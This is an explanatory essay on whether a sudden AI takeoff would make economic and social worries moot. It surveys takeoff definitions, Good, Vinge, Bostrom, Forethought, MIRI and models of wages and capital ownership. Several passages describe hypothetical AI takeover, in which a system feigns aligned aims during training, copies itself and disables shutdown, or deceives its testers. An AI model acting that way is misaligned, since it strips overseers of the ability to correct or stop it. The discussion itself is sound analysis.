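# Would a sudden AI takeoff make other concerns about economic and social disruption moot?

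## What a fast takeoff is

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that is roughly as capable as people to AI that is far more capable. In a fast takeoff, the transition takes days to months, which is too short for governments, courts or labour markets to respond. In a slow takeoff, it takes years, and AI has large effects on the economy before the transition is complete. Both are hypothetical, and people have argued since the 1960s over which to expect, if either. The argument has become more pressing as AI companies delegate more of their own research to their models.

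A takeoff is usually measured from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field. Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls both terms "very slippery." She notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean something milder by it than others do, which makes the gap they predict between AGI and superintelligence look longer than it should.

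Recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same, would drive a takeoff. Writers use the phrase to mean very different things. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, found that some people use it whenever a model's abilities help make better models. Others use it only when this feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or when the loop runs without people. METR stopped using it as a technical term. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity compounds.

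The prosaic version of a fast takeoff has arguably begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says of the maximalist version, "We are not there yet." A month earlier, Clark had put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI self-improvement might lead to one but does not guarantee it. A company's models could write most of its code, and each could help build the next, yet progress might still speed up only modestly. Even fully automated self-improvement would be slow if each cycle took a year.

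### Where the idea came from

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime German codes, made the argument twice. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine about as bright as a small lizard, then spending many times as much to match a human baby, and a little more to reach "the baby Newton". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far faster than any before, with medicine making giant strides every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

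The version that later writers quote is shorter. In Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than any that people can design.
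4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The weakest part of the argument is the move from better machines to an explosion. A machine that can improve its own design may improve it only slightly, and the next improvement may be smaller again. If successive designs added ten points of ability, then five, then two and a half, and so on, the total gain would never pass twenty. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise in 2010, in a passage that Cunningham reproduces. His "proportionality thesis" is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. That might or might not be true of AI research,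 and Good's definitions cannot settle it. The argument also sets no timescale, since its five steps would hold even if each round of redesign took a decade.

People who quote the passage often leave out the proviso about docility. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points this out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, and adds that they also omit the 1965 paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good was writing during the Cold War, and Barrat reads him as believing that people could get through it only with the help of better thinking than their own. But Good did not take control of the machine for granted, since the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected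 "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by the machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used "singularity" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for the point at which existing models of the world fail because something more intelligent than people is driving events. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the trigger would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved, and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". But he expected signs of its approach. Automation would replace higher and higher levels of job, a steadily smaller elite would do the truly productive work, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would come true. He also described a case where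 the singularity never happens because hardware progress levels off, leaving people with some very powerful machines but no runaway intelligence.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time they take to get from roughly human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his scheme, in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Many people would now call a takeoff of three months fast and one of five years slow, but Bostrom counted both as moderate. The length of a takeoff affects who has time to act. Over decades, governments can react and engineers can test each system before they build a stronger one, while over days nearly everything depends on the project where the takeoff happens.

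Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, without excluding a slow one. His argument relied on the idea of a crossover, the point past which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates how far an ordinary tool is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its staff's time, so its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. The guide finds Bostrom's argument unconvincing, and most doubts his assumption that heavy investment in human-level AI would either cause explosive growth by itself or soon bring the system to crossover. A model that writes its developer's code is a good deal closer to crossover than a search engine is, but how much closer would have to be measured.

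### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who agree that a takeoff would be sudden may still expect quite different things. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by calendar time, so a takeoff is sudden if only a few days or months pass between its start and end.

"Sudden" can also mean a break from the earlier trend. Katja Grace, a researcher quoted in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, measures such a break in years of past progress, so a ten-year discontinuity is one advance worth ten years at the old rate. The same post calls a takeoff continuous if it roughly follows what people would have predicted by extrapolating. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, gives nuclear weapons as an example of a jump in explosive power and computer processors as one of steadier progress. It treats continuity as a measure of surprise, separate from speed.

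In the remaining, economic sense, a takeoff is sudden if it arrives before any warning appears in growth figures. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2008 article that Cunningham also excerpts, put the world economy's doubling time at about 15 years. So a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense includes a period of growth several times faster than normal. It counts as slow only because everybody would notice that boom before the extreme part began.

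An event can be sudden in one of these ways and gradual in the others. If AI capabilities doubled in a month, then in a week, then in a day, progress would be very fast, but anyone who had noticed the pattern could have predicted it. A new training method, by contrast, might put AI ten years ahead of its trend overnight, with superintelligence still years away. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* suggests that smooth progress is, if anything, faster in calendar time, because developers start using AI for AI research earlier and the gains have longer to compound.

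In the fast takeoff that Cotra describes on Planned Obsolescence, AI automates AI research, and software improvements alone make it vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology barely changes during those months, so people outside AI companies see little and may get no economic warning, even if progress inside the companies is perfectly smooth. Then inventions that would have taken people centuries arrive within months, weeks or days. Cotra's slow takeoff relies on the same feedback loop, but the loop also requires automating physical work, such as making the hardware AI runs on. Outsiders would see it coming, but the world would still become unrecognisable within years.

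This economic sense of "sudden" matters most for worries about jobs and inequality. A takeoff with a long economic run-up would put people through years of disruption first, but without that run-up, the labour market could look fairly ordinary until shortly before the takeoff.

### The concerns at stake

The worries that a fast takeoff might make moot are mostly about work, money and politics:

- job loss, as AI does tasks that employers now pay people to do;
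- falling wages for people who keep their jobs but compete with cheap AI labour;
- inequality, if income shifts from workers to the owners of capital;
- concentrated ownership, with a few companies or states holding the best AI systems and the computers that run them;
- political unrest among people who lose income or standing;
- loss of trust in information, as people find it harder to tell AI-made text, images and video from the real thing.

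None of these requires superintelligence, and some are as old as the idea of the explosion. Good predicted in 1962 that robots designed by the main machines would cause unemployment, and that eliminating disease would cause overpopulation. He wrote that the machines would need to make useful political and economic suggestions "to compensate for the problems created by their own existence". Good expected unemployment to be one result of the explosion, whereas Vinge expected it beforehand, as a symptom.

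"Moot" means different things depending on whether the disruption comes before or after the takeoff. Unemployment that comes before would be moot if the takeoff cut it short. Unemployment that comes after would be moot only if AI ended it or no humans survived. Some people who take an intelligence explosion very seriously do not think such problems would go away. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges that the explosion itself would create, including how to allocate newly valuable resources in space and whether AI improves or distorts a society's ability to work out what is true. Forethought does not expect many of these challenges to go well by default, because people would have to deal with them much faster than their institutions can work.

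### Three claims that people run together

"A takeoff would make everything else moot" can express any of three claims. The first is about probability, either that a sudden takeoff is likely or that it is so unlikely that people can treat it as a black swan, Nassim Taleb's term for a rare, extreme event that people explain only afterwards. The second is that if a takeoff came, other concerns would lose their importance. People who hold the all-or-nothing view believe this because they expect AI either to disempower humanity permanently or to solve all its other problems, depending only on alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The third is that people should change what they work on now.

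Someone can think a takeoff very improbable and still believe it would override everything else if it came, or think it probable and expect the fight over who owns the machines to continue throughout. Neither the claim that a takeoff is likely nor the claim that it would override other concerns is enough to show that people should drop other work to try to influence one. That practical claim requires that work done today can change how a takeoff goes, and that it is worth more than the work people would drop.

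Advocates of working on AI disagree about how much of this they must show. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* holds that smarter-than-human AI could merit serious concern now even if it is a century or more away, so its practical advice does not depend on such AI arriving soon. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* calls AI the "brains of the operation" but grants that this does not automatically make it the right main focus, since other technologies or social forces might come first and deserve higher priority. The paper still favours concentrating on AI, while looking into many other areas at least shallowly.

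Calling a fast takeoff a "black swan" doesn't justify ignoring it. Taleb's definition includes extreme impact as well as rarity, and a rare event with a large enough impact can still be worth preparing for.

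## The argument that a takeoff would override every other concern

People who think a takeoff would make everything else unimportant tend to say so in passing. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who rejects the idea, summarized it in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). On this view, if a machine rapidly surpassed human intelligence, "social and economic problems would be the least of our worries", because the machine would pursue its own goals by manipulating people or using their bodies as raw material. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would benefit humanity enormously. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has described its aim as solving intelligence and then using that to solve everything else.

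Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A superintelligent system could outdo people at solving every kind of problem.
2. It would reach that level before governments, courts and markets could react.
3. From then on, the system's aims would settle what happens to everybody.
4. So if its aims are good, it will solve the problems people had before. If they are bad, those problems will be beside the point, because people will be dead or powerless.

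The conclusion could mean that a takeoff would make other concerns moot, so that nothing anyone did about them could make a difference. It could also mean only that the takeoff would matter more than they do. Doctors treat a heart attack before a broken wrist, but someone still has to set the wrist afterwards unless the patient dies or the heart treatment also heals bones. The all-or-nothing view therefore depends on aligned superintelligence resolving the other concerns too.

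Much of what people say in support of the argument ranks other concerns below a takeoff, which does not make those concerns moot. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a "superintelligence perspective" that many people in AI safety share. They expect recursive self-improvement within a few years, superintelligence quickly after that, and a transformed world very soon afterwards. If they are right, Williams writes, this is perhaps "the most important truth in the history of humanity". But these expectations don't cover what goals the systems would have or whom they would serve.

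### From ability to power

A system that could outdo every human expert would be most useful for problems that persist because nobody knows the answer, such as a disease with no known cure. Many social problems persist for other reasons. Economists can already describe several workable ways to tax the income from automated factories, but the owners and the workers want different ones. The system might find a deal that nobody had thought of, but it could not make both sides want the same thing, and they might not take its advice.

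William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse stress this last difficulty in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, March 2025). Government officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, but they choose their advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and ideological conformity. They might likewise follow a superintelligent adviser only when they liked its advice. Procurement rules and worries about data privacy could also keep the best systems out of government when officials most needed them.

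A system's aims will settle what happens to everybody only if it has power over factories, laws and people as well as ability, and the first two premises don't establish that it would have that power. People might hand it power gradually because it does each job better than they do. The system might pretend to share its developers' aims during training, then copy itself and disable the means of shutting it down. Or it might help an ambitious person who already commands soldiers, money or a company. Forethought expects this last danger to come earliest, since AI could surely take over more easily with willing human partners than without them.

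Control of physical industry would probably take longer. In 2025, Forethought compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but said they were improving quickly. People would have to help build the first really capable ones, so an automated industrial economy would grow fairly slowly at first. Once robots could build more robots and the factories to make them, output might double every few years or even every few months.

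Other writers doubt that AI will become an independent power at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects both utopian and dystopian visions because they treat AI as something like a separate species. Their definition of "normal" includes electricity and the internet, so they are not predicting that AI will have small effects.

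In a later post, Narayanan predicts that even if AI could do every task in most cognitive jobs, there would be no sudden break. Companies would give AI the tasks they understood well enough to specify, and people would do the essential but hard-to-formalise work in between. His main precedent is software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. Narayanan welcomes this human bottleneck because it gives people points at which to oversee the process. He thinks they could lose that control if AI systems ran the whole loop of self-improvement on their own, and suggests that regulators target that closed loop.

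The precedent comes from models that are still poor at the in-between work. In a fast takeoff, the new system would by definition be better than people at that work too, so companies would have less reason to keep people involved. Narayanan's argument does show that a system's ability doesn't automatically give it power. Somebody has to decide to remove people from the process, or fail to prevent their removal.

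The premise about speed also creates a problem for the argument. If a takeoff is too quick for institutions to respond, the world goes through it with whatever laws, leaders and owners it had at the start. Those starting conditions matter more than in a slow transition, when people could correct them.

### A century in a decade

Forethought rejects the all-or-nothing view that alignment is the only challenge affecting the outcome of an intelligence explosion. Its objection is more telling than a sceptic's would be, because Forethought accepts most of what believers in an explosion expect. It puts the chance of an explosion this century at more than half and thinks one could well begin within a decade. It also regards takeover by misaligned AI as a major risk that gets too little attention.

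Its case begins with a thought experiment in which everything that people discovered, invented and fought over between 1925 and 2025 happens in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

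People would not think or learn ten times faster, and elections would still happen every few years, so history would not simply take the same course in less time. Forethought therefore offers a second version, in which technology advances as it did over the century but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each invention and more pressure to act on it.

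Forethought thinks something like this is more likely than not if developers keep scaling up AI. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while Forethought estimates that the research effort AI could supply was growing about 25-fold a year in early 2025. Once AI research effort equals human research effort, the total grows at close to the AI rate.

More research effort doesn't produce proportionally more progress, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, Forethought calculates that fitting a century of progress into ten years would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. In its conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, but research effort grows fivefold a year, or about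 ten-million-fold over the decade.

That leaves a large margin, but the calculation treats all research as thinking, when some of it is waiting for cells to grow or for patients to respond to a drug. Forethought allows for this by raising the required increase to 10,000-fold, which the conservative scenario still exceeds a thousand times over. The size of that allowance is an assumption, and if a field depends on slow experiments, no amount of extra thinking will make up for them. Forethought responds that progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could be fast enough to compensate for slow fields, and that AI would design far better experiments. A very uneven acceleration is therefore more plausible than a uniform one.

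Whether a takeoff would make other concerns moot depends as much on how long its effects take as on what they are. An intelligence explosion could take months while its effects on the rest of the world took years. During those years people would still be earning a living or failing to, voting, and buying and selling land. Even if the fastest stage of a takeoff gave nobody time to respond, ordinary economic questions could still need answers for a long time afterward.

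### What can wait for superintelligence

Forethought considers the obvious objection to its list of challenges, which is that there is no point in preparing now for anything other than alignment, whether alignment fails or succeeds.

Forethought grants that this argument is sometimes right. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery enormously, searching for drug candidates by hand helps only until that AI arrives. Forethought would also postpone most work on nanotechnology and on technology for reshaping people's preferences, since both will probably come late in the takeoff, but it would still like a few people to become experts in them.

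Its first test for whether a problem can wait is when the problem arises. AI may be able to disrupt public reasoning before anyone can use AI to govern that disruption. A small group may be able to seize a country with AI of only intermediate ability. If it did, a later, much wiser system would not help, because the group would control that system too.

The next test is whether the chance to solve a problem will disappear. This can happen because early rules last. In 2025, Forethought expected countries to reach major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the previous significant agreement had lasted nearly 60 years. A chance can also disappear because the work is slow. Treaties can take years to negotiate. Politicians also serve for years at a time, so whoever holds office when a takeoff starts will probably hold it throughout.

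People will make some agreements only while they don't know who is going to win. Suppose the United States and China each think they might be first to superintelligence. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources afterwards to a 20% chance of having all of them, so they could agree in advance that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to make that deal. Similarly, within a country, almost everyone can support a rule against any small group taking over the government until it becomes clear which group could do so.

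Forethought admits that making such promises credible is very hard. A winner with superintelligence could break a treaty that only human courts and armies enforce. The parties might have to build the terms into the AI systems, which they can do only if they know how to align those systems. Such an agreement therefore can't replace alignment, though it adds to what alignment can achieve.

The last test is whether work done now would change the help people get from superintelligence. Developers are already setting norms for how their models behave, such as whether the models flatter users or assist someone trying to grab power. Governments can train civil servants and change procurement rules before a crisis. Access is also undecided, and might extend to nearly everyone or only to the leaders of a few companies. If events are moving fast, getting good advice to the right people even a few months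 earlier could make a large difference.

Forethought designed these tests largely for dangers such as coups, new weapons and races to claim resources in space. They give mixed results for everyday worries about work, money and politics. If a government starts a ten-year programme to retrain lorry drivers and a takeoff comes in the third year, most of the programme is wasted, like the hand-picked drug candidates. But the unemployment benefit that drivers received during those three years is not wasted, because it fed people at the time, and a takeoff cannot undo earlier hardship, however it ends.

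The question of who owns what is much harder to postpone. If AI and robots do most of the work, Forethought expects most income to go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistribute it. Everyone else would find it increasingly difficult to regain influence through hard work. Ownership is already less equal than income, and a takeoff would magnify whatever inequality existed when it began.

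Workers' bargaining power is even more clearly temporary. Forethought suggests that machine-learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain lines. They would need to do it soon, because they will lose most of their influence once AI can do their research. The same applies to workers who can shut down a port or a hospital today by striking. People who want a share of the gains from automation can demand it more effectively while employers still need them. A fast takeoff could therefore make questions about labour and inequality more urgent, even if it later made jobs unnecessary.

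### If alignment fails

Someone who holds the all-or-nothing view can accept all these examples and reply that they assume alignment works. If it doesn't, people permanently lose control of the world, and no preparation for the period after a takeoff will help them, whether it is a fair tax on capital, a power-sharing treaty or a well-trained civil service. On this view, alignment comes first, and since it may also be the hardest of these problems, people who can work on it should not work on anything else.

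This is a good argument for ranking alignment first, but it doesn't make the other concerns moot, because nobody knows beforehand whether alignment will fail. If alignment has an even chance of success, preparations for a world with aligned AI are half as likely to matter as they would be if success were certain. They would be useless only if alignment were certain to fail, and in that case alignment work would be useless too.

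The other concerns also affect alignment. Forethought warns that a race between countries or companies may reward whoever takes the most shortcuts on safety. Politics affects how intense that race is, and so whether alignment succeeds. Sometimes a measure that helps with one problem makes another worse. Merging the leading AI projects into one could reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it would also give a few people enormous power. Somebody who thought only about misalignment could easily choose a policy that made a human dictatorship more likely. Similarly, giving AI systems legal rights might lessen their incentive to seize power, but it could rule out some techniques for aligning them.

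The all-or-nothing view is weaker in the case where alignment succeeds. Developers could make a system do exactly what they intend without intending to solve everyone's problems. A system perfectly aligned with a dictator would keep that dictator in power. Forethought gives a less extreme example, in which an AI system is instructed both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders. Someone has to decide in advance how sure the system must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Developers who know how to make a system obey still have to decide whom it should obey. The all-or-nothing view assumes that this question is already settled or that an aligned system will settle it by itself.

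A defender could respond that developers should align the system with humanity as a whole, or with what people would want after careful reflection. That would answer much of the objection, if developers knew how to do it and were willing to. But they would make that choice before superintelligence existed, under pressure from investors, governments and rivals, so the distribution of power at that point would affect what they chose.

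The argument can support the claim that a takeoff matters more than most other concerns, if a takeoff is likely enough and people can do something useful about it. It supports a much narrower claim about mootness, which covers only work that would bring no benefit until after a takeoff and that an aligned system would either do better or make unnecessary. A slow retraining programme may fit that description, but relief for people who lose their jobs before a takeoff doesn't, and neither do decisions about who will own and control the machines.

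### Is the explosion the right dividing line?

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (20 November 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs is about an explosion. People argue over whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow AI development to stop it from running away. Smith has grown increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion to have, and suggests in the subtitle that it may be "the wrong frame".

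Smith sets out both sides of that dispute. The technology writer Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas doubt that an explosion is close, mainly because each further step in AI research seems to take more resources than the last. But METR finds that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to improve at AI research as they did at mathematics, where they went from hopeless to superhuman within a few years. Both sides treat the explosion as the most important thing to predict.

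Forethought and Smith raise different doubts. Forethought assumes an intelligence explosion and asks what else would matter during it, while Smith asks whether so much of the safety debate should depend on one.

The danger that worries Smith most shows why the distinction matters in practice. In *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026, 4 December), Smith calls AI biosecurity the most pressing and important issue facing humanity. Germs exploit weaknesses in the human body by accident as they reproduce. With AI's help, people could exploit those weaknesses on purpose, and Smith sees the current wave of cyberattacks as a sign that plenty of people are willing to try.

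An AI-assisted pandemic requires a system that is good enough at biology and a person who wants to kill. The system doesn't have to improve itself, have aims of its own or exceed human ability at anything else. Such a pandemic could therefore come before a takeoff, or without one, and if it were bad enough to halt AI research, it would make concern about a takeoff moot. Anyone who ranks concerns by how many people they could kill has to compare a takeoff with other catastrophes as well as with unemployment, and the takeoff would not automatically come first.

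## The outcomes proposed, from abundance to extinction

Economists and AI researchers have described several outcomes besides the two that the all-or-nothing view allows. In these, people survive and still have to settle who gets an income, who owns the machines and who makes the laws. Some of these outcomes could also happen without a takeoff.

### Abundance

AI could produce abundance by doing both research and physical work. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek (2023) calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips available in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That would roughly double the world's research workforce, and the stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. These researchers could look for cures and cheaper sources of energy. Physical output would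 grow much faster once robots could do every job, including building robots, because growth would no longer be limited by a shortage of workers.

Some people in Silicon Valley expect a "post-scarcity" world, where everyone can have what they need for free and money may become obsolete. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, traces the idea partly to science fiction such as *Star Trek* and doubts that scarcity would disappear. To an economist, a good is scarce if its price is above zero, so someone must still decide who gets it. Prices also cannot all fall relative to one another. If robots and human labour become cheap compared with housing, energy and food, those goods become expensive relative to wages, and a worker could struggle to pay the rent even during an enormous boom.

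Abundance helps everybody only if it is shared, and predictions of abundance tend to assume it will be. Like Forethought, Korinek expects that under markets alone, most of the gains would go to people who own capital and control AI. Sharing would cost these owners little. If workers earn 60% of output today and output grows tenfold, 6% of the new total would replace all of their current pay. Private charity might even be enough. If American billionaires gave away 1% of their wealth, that wealth would have to double about 16 times before they could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. In an economy that doubled every few months, this would take only a few years.

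Abundance from AI would end economic worries only if it were shared generously and the sharing were hard to reverse. Somebody would still have to choose to share it. People who lived comfortably on a share of AI's output might not need jobs or care who owned the machines, but they would care a great deal if the owners could stop the payments.

### Extinction or permanent loss of control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied alignment for two decades, expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), an essay mainly by Rob Bensinger, puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

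MIRI argues that AI will not stop near human ability. Computers run much faster than brains, and developers can sometimes enlarge an AI system just by connecting more chips. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against any professional to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI also expects a superintelligent system to pursue goals persistently, because finishing a long project in an unpredictable world requires adapting to obstacles and carrying on. The system would not need feelings to do this, just as a chess program does not need them to pursue a win.

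The system's goals would probably be the wrong ones. Developers reward behaviour they can observe, but they can't choose or inspect the goals that training produces. *The Problem* compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who like sugar and fat so much that they invented junk food. Whatever its goals were, the system would be more likely to achieve them if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. A clever system would therefore behave well until it was too strong for people to stop, so good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

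MIRI's minimum estimate of the AI's strength is that of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans, which would give them about two hundred years of thinking a week. MIRI accepts that experiments would not speed up to match, but expects such scientists to find ways to need fewer.

Some people hope that humans could make a living by trading with AI even if AI were better at everything. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a stronger party can gain from trading with a weaker one if each does what it is relatively best at. *The Problem* replies that comparative advantage protects the weaker party only while the stronger one gains more from trade than from force. Once people had cars, for example, they stopped trading with horses and turned the surplus ones into glue.

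When MIRI posted *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, the main objection in the comments was that the essay relies on a very fast takeoff. One commenter thought that a three-year period with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely, because people would already have many useful AI systems, some of them working on safety, when they faced superintelligence. The commenter also disputed the use of Go as a typical case, because in chess, mathematics and programming AI took years to go from doing the task at all to doing it better than the best people.

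A defender of the essay answered that a slower takeoff would leave the basic difficulty in place. If you raise a dragon in your city, the defender argued, everything you learn from the harmless baby has to apply to the adult on the first day it is strong enough to burn the city down, whether it takes a day or a decade to grow. The critic replied that people often apply lessons from one setting successfully in another, as when a machine built in America works in Australia, so MIRI has to explain why this step would probably fail. Its best explanation is that the system may be deceiving its testers. That is a serious reason for worry, but it doesn't justify a probability of 90%, because nobody knows how likely such deception is or how well developers could detect it by then.

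Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the claims about goals. An AI system might pursue a goal the way a person tries to make Walmart profitable, by planning and forecasting the market, without ever looking for ways to seize the world on Walmart's behalf. Its values might also turn out close enough to human ones. Grace suggests that AI might learn human values about as well as it learned faces from photographs, where it doesn't leave out features such as the nose. This would address an older worry that omitting one component of human values, such as boredom, would ruin the result. She accepts that the argument would fail if training produced a system that only pretended to share its developers' values.

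If everybody died, jobs, property and voting would no longer matter. If AI took permanent control but let some people live, the survivors might still trade among themselves, but no tax or election would affect the systems that controlled nearly all the resources.

### What happens to wages

Suppose instead that AI remains under human control and can do every job. The simplest model in Trammell and Korinek's review treats machines as perfect substitutes for workers, so that total output is

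Y = AK + BL

K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and A and B are the yearly output of each machine and each worker. Labour's share of income is BL / (AK + BL). If the workers and the machines each produce 100 units in total at first, and the machines' output doubles every year, then after ten years the machines produce 102,400 units and the workers still produce 100. Labour's share has fallen from a half to about 0.1%, but each worker earns as much as before.

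Wages would do better than this if people's skills stayed even slightly different from those of machines. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. When immigrants have different skills from existing workers, the existing workers' total pay rises, although those who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose. Similarly, a huge supply of machines would make any remaining human speciality more valuable.

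But wages could also fall, because workers depend on equipment that investors pay for. If robots became a better investment, investors would buy them instead, leaving workers with less equipment. When equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that workers' productivity must grow more than half as fast as robots' for wages to rise. If robots' productivity grew by 20% a year, workers' productivity would have to grow by more than 10%. Scarce land makes things worse for workers. If machines can replace people completely and only the machines are improving, wages fall towards zero while the economy booms.

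With Donghyun Suh, Korinek worked out how the transition might go:

- If some tasks always remain beyond machines and automation advances steadily, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise with it.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. Output ends up growing by 18% a year, so it doubles about every four years.
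- If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse in the third year.
- If AI automates a large amount of work at once but leaves some tasks to people for good, wages collapse and later recover, as investment in machines makes human labour scarce again.

Wages rise at first because automation lets people concentrate on what machines can't do yet. If machines take over half of the remaining human tasks, people can put twice as much effort into each task left, and they have more machine-made goods to work with. Wages start to fall when automation moves faster than the supply of machines can grow. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise a robust result, but think the later fall depends on how the transition unfolds. So workers could infer very little about their wages after full automation from good wages shortly before it.

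Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) is more optimistic about wages. In its model, a person's wage settles at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo as saying that average wages are higher after AGI "if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources". That condition leaves out land, which drives wages down in Trammell and Korinek's most pessimistic case. Restrepo agrees with them that labour's share of income goes to zero.

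Pay and labour's share of income can already move in opposite directions. In the United States, labour's share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation there would lower that share further but raise average wages. Inequality would still grow, because a few people own most of the capital.

A fast takeoff in software might not cause any of this immediately. Trammell and Korinek think labour would probably keep a positive share of income if AI automated only research, since people would still be needed to produce things. Jobs could therefore continue after superintelligence arrived, until robots could do that work, and a few might last longer. Korinek expects some customers to keep wanting human carers, athletes and priests, and thinks people may have to judge whether AI is acting in line with human values. Most of the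 growth would still go to the machines' owners.

### Who owns the machines

Today it is surprisingly hard to buy talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had better funding for most of its history, but SpaceX became far more successful. Rich people often can't tell who the best engineers are, and the best engineers may want to work for somebody else. This gives talented people without money a way to beat those who have it.

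AI that could do any job would close off that route. Any investor with enough computers could run a thousand copies of a brilliant AI engineer. People who owned a lot of capital when this became possible would keep their lead, even if a basic income kept everyone else comfortable.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, describe a possible far future in which the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control whole galaxies. They also note that many of the most valuable AI companies are now private, so the sultan of Oman can buy a stake in one directly but an ordinary American saving for retirement can't. Trammell and Patel think that unless the rich become far more generous, a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

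The economist Brian Albrecht, replying in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), found it hard to separate the parts of the argument he was answering: how easily machines can replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out, who really pays a tax on capital, and whether countries would cooperate. Any of these could change how unequal the result would be. For instance, a country that taxed its robots heavily might lose them to its neighbours, which is why the tax would have to be worldwide.

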